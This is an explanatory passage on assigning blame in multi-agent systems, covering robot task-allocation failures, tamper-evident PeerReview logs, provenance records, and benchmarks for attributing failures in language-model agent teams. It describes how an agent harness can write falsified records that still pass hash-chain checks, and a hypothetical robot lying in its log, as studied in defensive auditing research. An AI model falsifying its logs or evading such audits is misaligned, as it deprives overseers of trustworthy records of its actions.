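In standard CBBA, agents repeatedly exchange whole lists, so a later message usually makes up for a lost one. Some versions send less. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses a variant in which a satellite sends a short message each time it changes its bundle by making or dropping a bid. The message contains the satellite's identity, the task and the score. Suppose the factory robots do the same, and that they send each message only once and never pass on each other's bids.

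Now the message with robot 1's bid of 9 for the valve reaches robot 3 but not robot 2. After the first round, the three logs are:

| Log of | Sent | Received | Winners on its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Valve 9, pump 3 | From 2: valve 8, pump 5. From 3: valve 5, pump 2 | Valve: 1. Pump: 2 |
| Robot 2 | Valve 8, pump 5 | From 1: pump 3. From 3: valve 5, pump 2 | Valve: 2. Pump: 2 |
| Robot 3 | Valve 5, pump 2 | From 1: valve 9, pump 3. From 2: valve 8, pump 5 | Valve: 1. Pump: 2 |

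Robots 1 and 2 both drive to the valve and collide in the passage leading to it. Which of them should have been there?

Robots 1 and 2 each appear as the clear winner in their own logs. An investigator who had only one of these logs would probably blame the other robot. Robot 3's log shows that robot 1 made the higher bid, but it doesn't show that robot 2 still listed itself as the winner.

With all three logs, the investigator can see that robot 1 sent a bid of 9, that robot 3 received it and that robot 2 has no record of it. The highest bid wins, so the valve belonged to robot 1, but robot 2 followed the rules on the information it had. The logs can't show whether the radio lost the message or robot 2 received it and failed to store it. If robot 2 might have deleted the entry, the investigator would need tamper-evident logs, such as those in the PeerReview system.

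Lining up the logs is harder when robots don't work in rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends an asynchronous version of CBBA to deal with more of the practical problems of running in real time. Without shared round numbers, an investigator has to order the messages by timestamp, which is reliable only if the robots' clocks agree.

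### One task with no working holder

A different failure can happen even if every message arrives. Start again from the correct allocation, with robot 1 on its way to the valve and robot 2 at the pump. Robot 2 finishes early, is now close to the valve and bids 11 for it:

| Time | Log of robot 1 | Log of robot 2 | Log of robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:03:58 | | Pump finished | |
| 09:04:00 | | Sent: valve 11 | |
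| 09:04:01 | Received from 2: valve 11. Released valve. Winner: 2 | | Received from 2: valve 11. Winner: 2 |
| 09:04:20 | | Moving to valve | |

Robot 2 then breaks down, and the valve is still leaking when a worker walks past at 09:30. Someone who read only robot 1's log or only robot 3's could think the valve was being taken care of. Robot 2's log stops at 09:04:20, but the robot may have had nothing more to record. Together, the three logs date the handoff to within about a second and show that robot 1 released the valve only after a higher bid, but they don't show when robot 2 broke down.

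No working robot neglected a duty here, because none was required to check that the winner was still working. In MURDOCH, the auctioneer would have had that duty. In ALLIANCE, each robot assumes that a teammate has stopped functioning if the teammate is silent for a set time. The designers of the factory system left this check out, much as the company in the payment example left out a safe handoff. Nobody directly assigned the valve to robot 2, but the designers in effect decided who would get it when they wrote the scoring formula and the rules that obliged the other robots to accept its bid.

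The bids may not even show whether the handoff made sense. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes an implementation of the single-task algorithm in which a robot keeps its original winning bid while it moves. If robot 1 did this, its bid of 9 would be four minutes old, from when it was much further from the valve. The log would show 11 beating 9 even if robot 1 had almost arrived. An investigator would need the robots' positions as well as their bids to notice how close it was.

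### Looking for disagreement

In the collision, each log made sense by itself, and the fault lay in how the robots coordinated. Meir Kalech and Gal Kaminka developed ways to diagnose such failures. In *On the Design of Social Diagnosis Algorithms for Multi-Agent Teams* (2003), they assume that team members must agree on certain things, and they look for the differing beliefs behind a disagreement. They split diagnosis into phases, designed alternative algorithms for each, and tested combinations on thousands of failure cases. Centralising the work of narrowing down possible explanations was key to sending fewer messages. Computing time depended mainly on how much the agents reasoned about one another.

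Kalech and Kaminka's *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (2005) models how agents should coordinate using two relations. Concurrence requires agents to be in certain states at the same time, and mutual exclusion forbids it. A diagnosis is a set of agents whose abnormal behaviour would explain why a relation was broken. They prove that finding such diagnoses is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any method to do it quickly for every large team.

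In the factory, a mutual exclusion rule for the valve would catch the collision as soon as someone compared the lists of robots 1 and 2. The investigator would still need the bids to determine which robot was at fault, since removing either one would resolve the conflict. A search for disagreement would miss the breakdown, because all three lists name robot 2 as the holder of the valve, even though that assignment is no longer useful.

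Some newer allocation methods check for disagreements while the team is working. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), each robot draws a graph linking any two teammates whose claims conflict, for example because both claim the same task. It then adopts one robot's allocation for each linked group. If a robot stored these graphs, an investigator could see which disagreements it had detected and how it settled them. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (Lujak, Giordani and colleagues, 2020) likewise calls for fleets to detect coordination faults and recover from them. In its model, a vehicle can lose its task on the way but not after it arrives, which makes it easier to tell who was responsible at the scene.

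### Reallocation in newer systems

Recent systems reassign tasks more flexibly, but some of them leave less evidence. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) uses CBBA robots for comparison. These robots start a new exchange mainly when their bundles change, and a robot that loses a task moves on to the next one in its bundle. This reduces communication, but a long silence may then be normal, so an investigator can't treat it as a sign of a breakdown unless the robots also regularly signal that they are still running.

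Calvo and Capitán (2024), in *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios*, use a planner that monitors the mission. If a robot is late, the planner tries to repair the plan, and if a robot fails, it recalculates the whole plan. A failure can therefore change the tasks of robots that are working properly, so an investigator needs every version of the plan and when each took effect.

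*Behavior Tree Capabilities for Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation with Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Heppner, Oberacker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which any robot can auction a task to a teammate during the mission. When the teammate finishes, the software clears every trace of the task from the program environment where it ran. This keeps the teammate ready for its next job but leaves it with no record of the work unless a separate log exists.

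Language models can also assign the tasks. *COHERENT* (Liu et al., 2024) describes a team of flying robots, robotic dogs and robotic arms in which a central language model divides a job into subtasks and assigns them. Each robot reports back on its subtask, and the central model adjusts the plan. As in the contract net, the assigner is identifiable. An investigator can recalculate a numerical bid from a robot's position and scoring formula, but a language model may give a different answer the second time, so the log has to include the exact prompt and reply. Even then, the reason the model gives for an assignment may not be what produced it.

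### Asking the robots

Investigators can sometimes question the robots as well as read their logs. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose agents that can explain their actions to a person or another agent and answer follow-up questions. Their example is a fictional earthquake response in which a human operator supervises ground robots and drones from several countries.

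A delivery robot, S1, is taking supplies to a zone where another robot, C3, is rescuing casualties. S1 is blocking C3's way. Rescue has priority, so S1 agrees to take another route, which should delay it by an hour. On the new route it meets a hazard that isn't on its map. The team has to move a debris-clearing robot, D8, from its existing work to help. S1 loses several more hours, and the wounded get much worse.

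The operator asks S1 why it didn't take the direct route. S1 answers that C3 was there, and C3 confirms that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue. The operator then asks why S1 didn't request a mapping flight. S1 cites its rule, which allows a request only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

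S1 had followed its rule, so the operator lowers the rule's age limit to one hour. The operator also sends the supplies on a large drone and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator, who had been asking why a robot was late, made a mistake by not consulting a technician.

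A list of bids and winners could not have supported that inquiry. Whenever an agent makes a decision, Cranefield and Oren want it to record the relevant state of the world, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the results. S1's record would include the age of the map and the rule about mapping flights. They accept that there may be no provably correct choice of what to record, because the agent can't be sure which details someone will later find relevant.

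They also describe a principle from earlier work by Baldoni and colleagues that an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. Contract net bids are binding, so a bid could count as acceptance. In the payment example, agent C had accepted nothing when the $42,000 left, so on this principle it would not be accountable for failing to check the payment.

Questioning works well in the earthquake story because S1 and C3 are both still running and tell the truth. Robot 2 in the factory can't answer after its breakdown. An honest robot can also be wrong, like Parker's robot with the dirty camera, which would report that it was unloading the truck. Parker assumes that the robots are honest, as do Gerkey and Matarić. Without that assumption, even three complete logs may not be enough. If robot 1 had deliberately sent its bid of 9 only to robot 3 and logged it as sent to both, the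 logs would be the same as if a message had been lost.

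## PeerReview: proving which machine broke the protocol

If robot 1 in the factory lied about sending its bid, nobody could detect the lie even from all three logs together. Computer scientists already knew this problem from distributed systems, in which separate machines cooperate only by exchanging messages. They needed a way to order events from different logs and a way to catch a machine whose log is false.

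### Ordering events without a shared clock

Investigators can't simply sort the entries from several machines by time, because the machines' clocks disagree. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks*, a set of lecture notes, adds that in a large system many events may share a timestamp. Leslie Lamport, in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* (1978), ordered events by whether one could have influenced the other. Event *a* *happens before* event *b* in three cases:

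1. Both occur on the same machine, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its arrival.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happens before the other. They may be hours apart, but no chain of messages links them, so the messages can't show which came first.

*Vector clocks* record this order. *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) credits them to Mattern in 1989. Every machine keeps a list of counters, one for each machine. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. The receiver compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger value for each counter, then adds one to its own counter. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when none of *a*'s counters is larger than *b*'s and at least one is smaller.

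Here is the handoff from the payment example without its clock times. The counters are for the planner, B and C, in that order:

| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Planner sends B the message to stop | [1, 0, 0] |
| Planner sends C the message to start | [2, 0, 0] |
| B receives its message and stops | [1, 1, 0] |
| C receives its message and starts | [2, 0, 1] |

The last two events are concurrent, because B's counter is larger in one and the other two counters are larger in the other. These logs therefore can't show whether the company went without a checker for a while or had two at once. Lamport's own clocks, which use a single counter per machine, would number B's stop 2 and C's start 3, but the lower number doesn't show that B stopped first.

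Suppose the planner uses the safer handoff and releases B only after C confirms. C starts at [1, 0, 1] and B stops at [3, 1, 2], so C started first. The logs now prove there was no gap, even if every clock was wrong. They still can't show how long the overlap lasted, and the proof fails if a machine falsifies its counters.

### Logs that a machine can't quietly rewrite

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is designed to detect *Byzantine* faults in networks whose machines belong to organisations that may not trust each other. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the agreed protocol, whether caused by a bug, a break-in or deliberate cheating.

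Each machine logs its inputs and outputs in order and links the entries with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of some data. In practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*, a type *t*, some content *c* and this hash:

*h<sub>k</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>k−1</sub>* ‖ *s<sub>k</sub>* ‖ *t<sub>k</sub>* ‖ *H*(*c<sub>k</sub>*))

*H* is the hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it.

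A dishonest machine could still rewrite its whole log and recalculate all the hashes. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that such a chain reveals tampering only to someone with a trusted copy of its latest hash. PeerReview distributes these copies by having a machine sign an entry's sequence number and hash with its private key and send the result, an *authenticator*, to another machine. The authenticator commits the sender to that entry and every entry before it.

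The sender logs each message and attaches an authenticator. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message too, and returns an acknowledgement with its own authenticator. Each side then has signed proof that the other logged the message. Neither can fake the receipt of a message, because the log entry would lack the sender's signature.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender gives the message to the receiver's *witnesses*, a set of machines assigned to check the receiver, and they forward it. This would help with robot 1, because an honest robot 1 would have either a signed acknowledgement from robot 2 or a record of having contacted robot 2's witnesses. If it had neither, it couldn't simply blame the radio.

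A machine might also keep two logs and show each to a different audience. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a server with 10 units of storage that grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each grant looks fine by itself. But both clients pass the server's authenticators to its witnesses, which request all the log entries between the earliest and the latest. The server must return a single chain containing every hash it signed, which it can't do if it kept two logs.

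The witnesses then check the machine's behaviour. A witness starts a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the software the machine is supposed to run, from a saved state in the log. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log. After granting 8 of its 10 units, the storage server should make the second client wait. If the log shows that the server granted that client 5 units, the log proves the fault, and any other machine can repeat the check.

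### Exposed or only suspected

A machine is *exposed* when another has proof of its misbehaviour, such as a failed replay or two signed hashes that don't fit on one chain. It is *suspected* when it hasn't acknowledged a message or answered a witness's request. Exposure is permanent, but a suspected machine can clear itself by answering. The distinction is necessary because other machines can't tell a machine that ignores a message from one with a slow connection.

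Agent C would have benefited from this caution. If the planner had complained at 10:02:20 that C wasn't acknowledging its new role, the witnesses would have suspected C, then cleared it at 10:02:31, when C received the message and acknowledged it. Even the signed acknowledgement wouldn't show whether the network or C had been slow.

PeerReview has two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if a machine persistently ignores a correct machine's message in a way that others can detect, every correct machine eventually suspects it for good. If a machine sends a message that breaks the protocol, or keeps inconsistent logs, and the effects reach a correct machine, then every correct machine eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty machine involved.
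- *Accuracy*: no correct machine ever exposes another correct machine or suspects it forever.

The second part of completeness is a limited guarantee, because the machine caught may be an accomplice that concealed the fault rather than the machine that committed it. Accuracy matters more to anyone accused, because it ensures that a machine that followed the protocol can always show that it did.

The guarantees rest on six assumptions:

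1. The software under audit is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs.
2. A message between correct machines eventually arrives if the sender keeps trying.
3. Nobody can break the hash function.
4. Each machine has a signing key tied to one identity, and nobody can forge a correct machine's signature.
5. Every machine can obtain the reference implementation for every other.
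6. For each machine, either it or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

If the sixth fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still won't accuse a correct machine.

It also can't verify that an input from the outside world is true. A faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and its log would replay perfectly. Detection comes only after a fault has occurred. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone isn't enough where a fault does irreversible harm, such as when a cash machine pays out money. The $42,000 payment would have left the account before any witness looked at the log.

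### Tests and overhead

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST, and a video streaming system whose viewers forward the stream to each other. In ePOST, they made three machines falsely deny that a stored object existed. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, and the service then restored the missing copies. In the video test, one of 100 viewers tried to receive the stream without forwarding it. When it refused outright, the others exposed it and stopped sending to it. When it forwarded only when challenged, it received most of the video but had to send more data than an honest viewer.

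The researchers needed a 467-line patch to make the software deterministic. Before the patch, for instance, the file system sometimes used the ID of the running process as a random number.

The costs varied by application:

| | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty file-system request | 0.078 milliseconds | 1.624 milliseconds |
| File-server capacity, two witnesses per server | Full | About one third |
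| Traffic per ePOST machine, five witnesses each | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

Signatures caused most of the delay in the first row. A delay of about 1.5 milliseconds would be negligible compared with the seconds a language model may take to reply. Capacity fell because each server also had to replay the work of two others, although servers could put this off until quiet periods. ePOST's logs grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour on each machine.

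Larger networks need more witnesses. If a fraction φ of *N* machines may be faulty, the full guarantee requires φ*N* witnesses for each machine, rounded up, so a network of 1,000 machines with 10% faulty needs 100. Designers can instead accept a small probability *P* that some machine has only faulty witnesses. They then need enough witnesses, ψ, to satisfy

1 − (1 − φ<sup>ψ</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ *P*

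Nine witnesses are enough for the same network at a one-in-a-million risk. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that ePOST could grow to about 130 machines with the full guarantee and to over 10,000 if it also checked the consistency of logs at random. Few teams of agents are near that large, so size is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Who did what, and for whom

A PeerReview log proves that the planner sent C a message, but it has no standard way to record that the message made C the checker or that C was working for the planner. The PROV model provides one. Besides agents, it has *entities* (such as files and messages) and *activities* (things that happen over time). An *association* links an agent to an activity and can give the agent's role and its *plan*, the steps it meant to follow.

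In W3C's notation, with the dates left out, the handoff from B to C could look like this:

```
activity(reassigning, 10:02:14, 10:02:14)
wasAssociatedWith(reassigning, planner, -, [prov:role="orchestrator"])

activity(checking1, 10:00:00, 10:02:15)
wasAssociatedWith(checking1, B, rules, [prov:role="checker"])
actedOnBehalfOf(B, planner, checking1)

activity(checking2, 10:02:31, -)
wasAssociatedWith(checking2, C, rules, [prov:role="checker"])
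actedOnBehalfOf(C, planner, checking2)
wasInformedBy(checking2, reassigning)
```

A dash marks an empty field. There are two checking activities because the role was reassigned, and "rules" is the plan for both. The last line records that C's checking used the planner's message, which the reassignment produced.

Here each agent's role changes when its own message arrives, but the planner's owner might prefer to date the start of C's checking to 10:02:14. PROV can keep both versions because it lets an author group statements in a named *bundle* and record who wrote it. A payer and a supplier could each file a bundle, and an investigator could merge them and still know who wrote each account.

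The delegation links also form a chain, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that following it gives the full line from an agent back to its ultimate principal. However, large graphs may be too slow to search while agents are working. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) offers some reassurance about speed. It describes an experimental system that seals the record of an agent's run with signatures and hashes and links runs in a PROV-like graph. On a graph with ten million links, 99% of searches five steps deep finished within about 46 milliseconds, though a search can find only delegations that were recorded.

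### Extending PROV to AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) added types for AI agents, their tools, the prompts they send to a model, the model and its responses. Its test case comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are developing a system to control a metal 3D printer. As the printer builds each layer, sensors measure it, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layers, and another program scores them. An agent using the language model GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole part.

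If the choice at layer 2 looks strange, a user can trace it back to the exact prompt and response, and then to the sensor data. They can also search forward for later layers it affected. Souza and colleagues ran these searches on a workflow that imitated the printing system, because the live link between sensors and simulation wasn't finished.

These searches help more with finding what caused a result than with finding whose duty it was. All five examples trace data and decisions, and none identifies who held a role or who delegated it. The software recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the model allows more detail. A team that reassigns roles would need to add the associations and delegation links from the handoff above.

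PROV also has no relation for evidence that conflicts with a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, proposes adding "support" and "contradict" relations. In the payment example, standard PROV can show that agent A used the $4,200 invoice to prepare the $42,000 payment, but not that the invoice contradicts the payment.

### Signed records for language-model agents

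Much of PeerReview works without predicting what an agent will do. Signatures show who sent a message, linked logs and acknowledgements show the order of events, and authenticators held by others reveal altered log entries. These methods work for language-model agents, and newer systems such as *AUDITA* (2026) build on them to calculate degrees of responsibility. A signature on the planner's message would prove that the planner sent it, but not whose authority the planner was acting under.

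PeerReview's protection depends on different parties holding the keys and logs, but in today's agent software, one program usually writes all the records. This program is the *harness*, which passes messages between a model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs, either leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The chain passed verification every time because nobody had altered the records after the harness wrote them.

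Logs can also have gaps when the software isn't malicious. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls that the model had made out of its log. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

Dai and colleagues' remedy, like PeerReview's, adds a second writer. A separate program recorded the traffic between harness and model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed. Comparing the two records detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms among 84 unaltered records. If one harness runs the planner, B and C, signatures exchanged between those agents add little, because the same program could write both ends of every message. The company would need an outside writer, or copies from the model's provider.

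### Replaying a language model

PeerReview's audit step is harder to transfer because a language model can answer the same prompt differently even with its *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can change the order of addition. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at zero temperature produced 80 different outputs.

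Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines describes calculations whose results don't depend on batch size, and *LLM-42* (2026) gets repeatable output by rechecking the generated text in batches of a fixed shape. Deliberate randomness is also manageable, because *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) shows how auditors can verify a machine's past random choices without being able to predict its future ones. But an outside investigator would need a lot of information for an exact replay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the model version, exact prompt, hardware, software drivers and other requests in the batch, among many other things, and warns that even all of these don't guarantee the same output.

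Investigators can work around this in two ways. The simpler way is to treat the model's reply as a logged input, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does, and replay only the ordinary program around it. This can show that the harness mishandled a reply, but it doesn't test the reply itself. NovaFabric has a similar mode, which never contacted a live model in ten test scenarios. But only two of the ten workloads that used tools finished, because the system didn't yet replay the tools' responses.

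The other way is to accept a near match. Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model with the same random seed and measure how much the original output differs from the rerun. Over 98% of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model produces, were identical. The method could reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

Even a perfect replay of a language model wouldn't detect faults the way it does in PeerReview. For a file server, the reference implementation defines correct behaviour, so a mismatch means a fault. But rerunning a language model only tests whether that model produced the text. If agent A's model wrote $42,000 by mistake, a faithful rerun would write $42,000 again, and A would pass the audit.

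The company would need a separate statement of what A should have done. Haeberlen and colleagues note that auditors can check a signed record against written rules instead of replaying it. "The payment must equal the amount on the invoice" is easy to check, and A's log shows that A broke this rule, however random the model is. A duty such as "flag anything suspicious" is much harder to turn into a rule that a program can apply.

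### When the role changes

Reassigning a role changes which rules apply to an agent. If a witness kept auditing B by the checker's rules after 10:02:15, B would seem to neglect payments that were no longer its job. PROV's plan field could record which rules each agent was following and when, but an agent's owner could fill it in wrongly.

If the designers know all the roles in advance, they can write one specification that covers every role and the rule for switching between them. A reassignment is then an ordinary message in the log. Once the witness reaches the planner's message reassigning B, it no longer requires B to check payments. B has committed to the order of entries in its log, and that order determines which payments B received while it was still the checker.

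B and C would both pass this kind of audit, because B stopped when told to and C started when its message arrived. The planner would pass too, unless its rules required it to wait for C's confirmation. Only A would fail, for submitting the wrong amount, even though the handoff had left nobody to catch the mistake.

Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. For example, members of a shared storage system may choose how much space to contribute. If they are allowed to contribute nothing, a freeloader breaks no rule, and PeerReview can expose freeloaders only after the designers set a minimum. The company could likewise require the planner to keep the old checker until the new one confirms. A planner that then left a gap would break the protocol, and a witness could prove it.

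This doesn't work when an orchestrator makes up roles as it goes, perhaps by telling C to "keep an eye on the larger payments". That role has no written specification, and C and the planner may reasonably disagree about whether $42,000 counts as large. A signed log would preserve the exact instruction and everything C did afterwards, but a person would have to decide whether C had done its job.

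## Who&When and TraceElephant: finding the agent at fault in a language-model team

A signed log can prove which messages each agent sent and received, but somebody still has to read it and decide which agent went wrong. For a team of language-model agents, this can mean reading more than a hundred steps written in ordinary English. *Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether language models can do this. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes failure attribution as a distinct and rapidly growing field.

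### How frameworks give out roles

A *framework* is the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. It also determines how agents get their roles and how much of that process appears in the log.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed pipeline, in which designers choose the roles and their order in advance. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) cites two well-known examples. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and tester and working through set stages. In MetaGPT, agents acting as product managers and architects must produce requirements and designs before coding starts.

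Magentic-One has a fixed set of specialist agents, such as one that operates a web browser and another that opens local files. The specialists keep their roles throughout the run, while an orchestrator plans the work and decides as the run proceeds which agent takes the next piece.

Captain-Agent goes further and assembles a new team for each task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a controlling agent builds and coordinates the team while it plans and carries out the work. The controller gives each member a name, instructions and tools, so a role may exist only in instructions it wrote minutes earlier.

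Agents can also hand work directly to each other. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes the marks that a handoff leaves in a log, such as an arrow followed by the recipient's name, or a call to a tool whose name means "delegate to X". If there is no such mark, the software looks for the most recent earlier message in which another agent mentions the recipient. This is only a clue, since a message can mention an agent without giving it work.

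In ChatDev or Magentic-One, an agent's name is a good guide to its duties. For a Captain-Agent team, an investigator also needs the controller's instructions and, if one agent handed work directly to another, the handoff message.

### Who&When: the first test

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started the field with a dataset called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require several steps of research. The logs come from Magentic-One and 126 teams built by Captain-Agent. The Captain-Agent logs have at most ten steps, while some Magentic-One logs have 130.

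Three experts named the agent and step at fault in each log and explained why. This took about 84 hours in total. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until they agreed.

They were looking for the *decisive error*. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t* of a failed run τ. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later actions to fit. Call the new run τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>, and let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake is decisive if

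*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is the culprit.

Taken strictly, this definition requires rerunning the job with the correction. The experts instead judged from the log what would have happened. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a later dataset, did not have to run the correction either.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the culprits in three ways. In the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In *step-by-step*, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers wrong. In *binary search*, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half, and so on until one step is left. These are the average scores over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer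 to the original question:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best published scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent, but it then found the exact step less often than random guessing would.

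The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many logs. Across the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent most often at fault, which was the one that operated the web browser. This could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it doesn't justify holding an agent responsible for a particular loss.

In the test's all-at-once method, the prompt also tells the model to choose one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. *CARE* (2026) describes a more careful system, built to improve customer-service agents. Where feasible, the system replays a failure while separately changing the model, its instructions and its tools, and it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown" if it can't isolate the cause. An inquiry that may cost somebody money should also allow a finding of several causes or an unknown one.

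Who&When records little about who assigned the work. For Captain-Agent, it keeps only the final version of each team and that version's history, so earlier changes to the team are missing. Chen and colleagues note that these logs also omit the choice of the next speaker. An investigator therefore can't always tell why an agent got its turn.

### Where scores stand now

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, applied the definition of a decisive error by rerunning jobs. For each failed run, a language model given the right answer proposes a small correction at the first step, and the software replays the job from there. If the run still fails, the software tries the next step. The first correction that makes the run succeed identifies the agent at fault. They also damaged single steps in successful runs and kept the cases that then failed. They used more than 2,000 labelled failures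 to train a small model, which beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Replay gives better evidence than a reader's guess, but it isn't conclusive. A rerun may fail because the proposed fix was poor, and a single success may be luck.

By November 2026, scores on Who&When were much higher. With the correct answers available, Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, named the right agent in 69.6% of runs using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the right step in 46.7% using GLM-5.3-Flash. CoLFA starts at the final result and works backwards through handoffs and repeated details, such as a number that appears in two agents' messages. It then shows the analysing model those steps in detail and the rest in outline. When the researchers showed every step in detail instead, step accuracy fell from 46.7% to 42.4%. Records of who passed what to whom therefore seem to help, although the experiment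 doesn't separate the effect of handoffs from that of repeated details.

Long logs remain hard even for better models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the old all-at-once method found the right step in only two of the 58 Magentic-One runs. Luo and colleagues also tried CoLFA on LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps. Without access to the correct answers, it found the exact step in 23.6% of the logs at best, and came within five steps in 36.2%.

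Some much higher scores come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the outcome changed. The causal labels are firm because the errors were inserted deliberately. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program on patterns of words and characters. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the text-only runs, but in only 27.1% of natural failures from TraceElephant.

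That gap is a reason to distrust the 90.9%. The program still scored 86.8% after Duan and colleagues removed the task and masked the meaningful words, so its score depended little on the content of the error. It may have learned what inserted errors look like. On frameworks absent from its training data, it found the faulty step in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% achieved by always choosing the last step.

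### TraceElephant: what the agents could see

Who&When mostly records agents' outputs and omits much of their input. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21%, a developer cannot reliably determine the culprit from the outputs alone. Each of those cases still has a label, so matching the label doesn't show that the log contained enough evidence to support it.

TraceElephant, released in April 2026, is a benchmark that includes the missing inputs. A small program placed between the agents and the language model recorded every request and reply. The record of each step includes the agent's name, everything the model received, its output and any tool results the program could observe. The benchmark also includes each agent's standing instructions, the design of the system and the code to run it again.

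TraceElephant draws on 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 85 by Captain-Agent, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use components count as separate parties. Three experts with the full record of each failed run independently labelled the agent and step at fault, and they often disagreed about the step. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

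The best method without replay let GPT-4o look through the trace and open whichever steps it wanted. Chen and colleagues also tested what happened when they took information away or allowed replay:

| Available to the analysing model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, but no correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |
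| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

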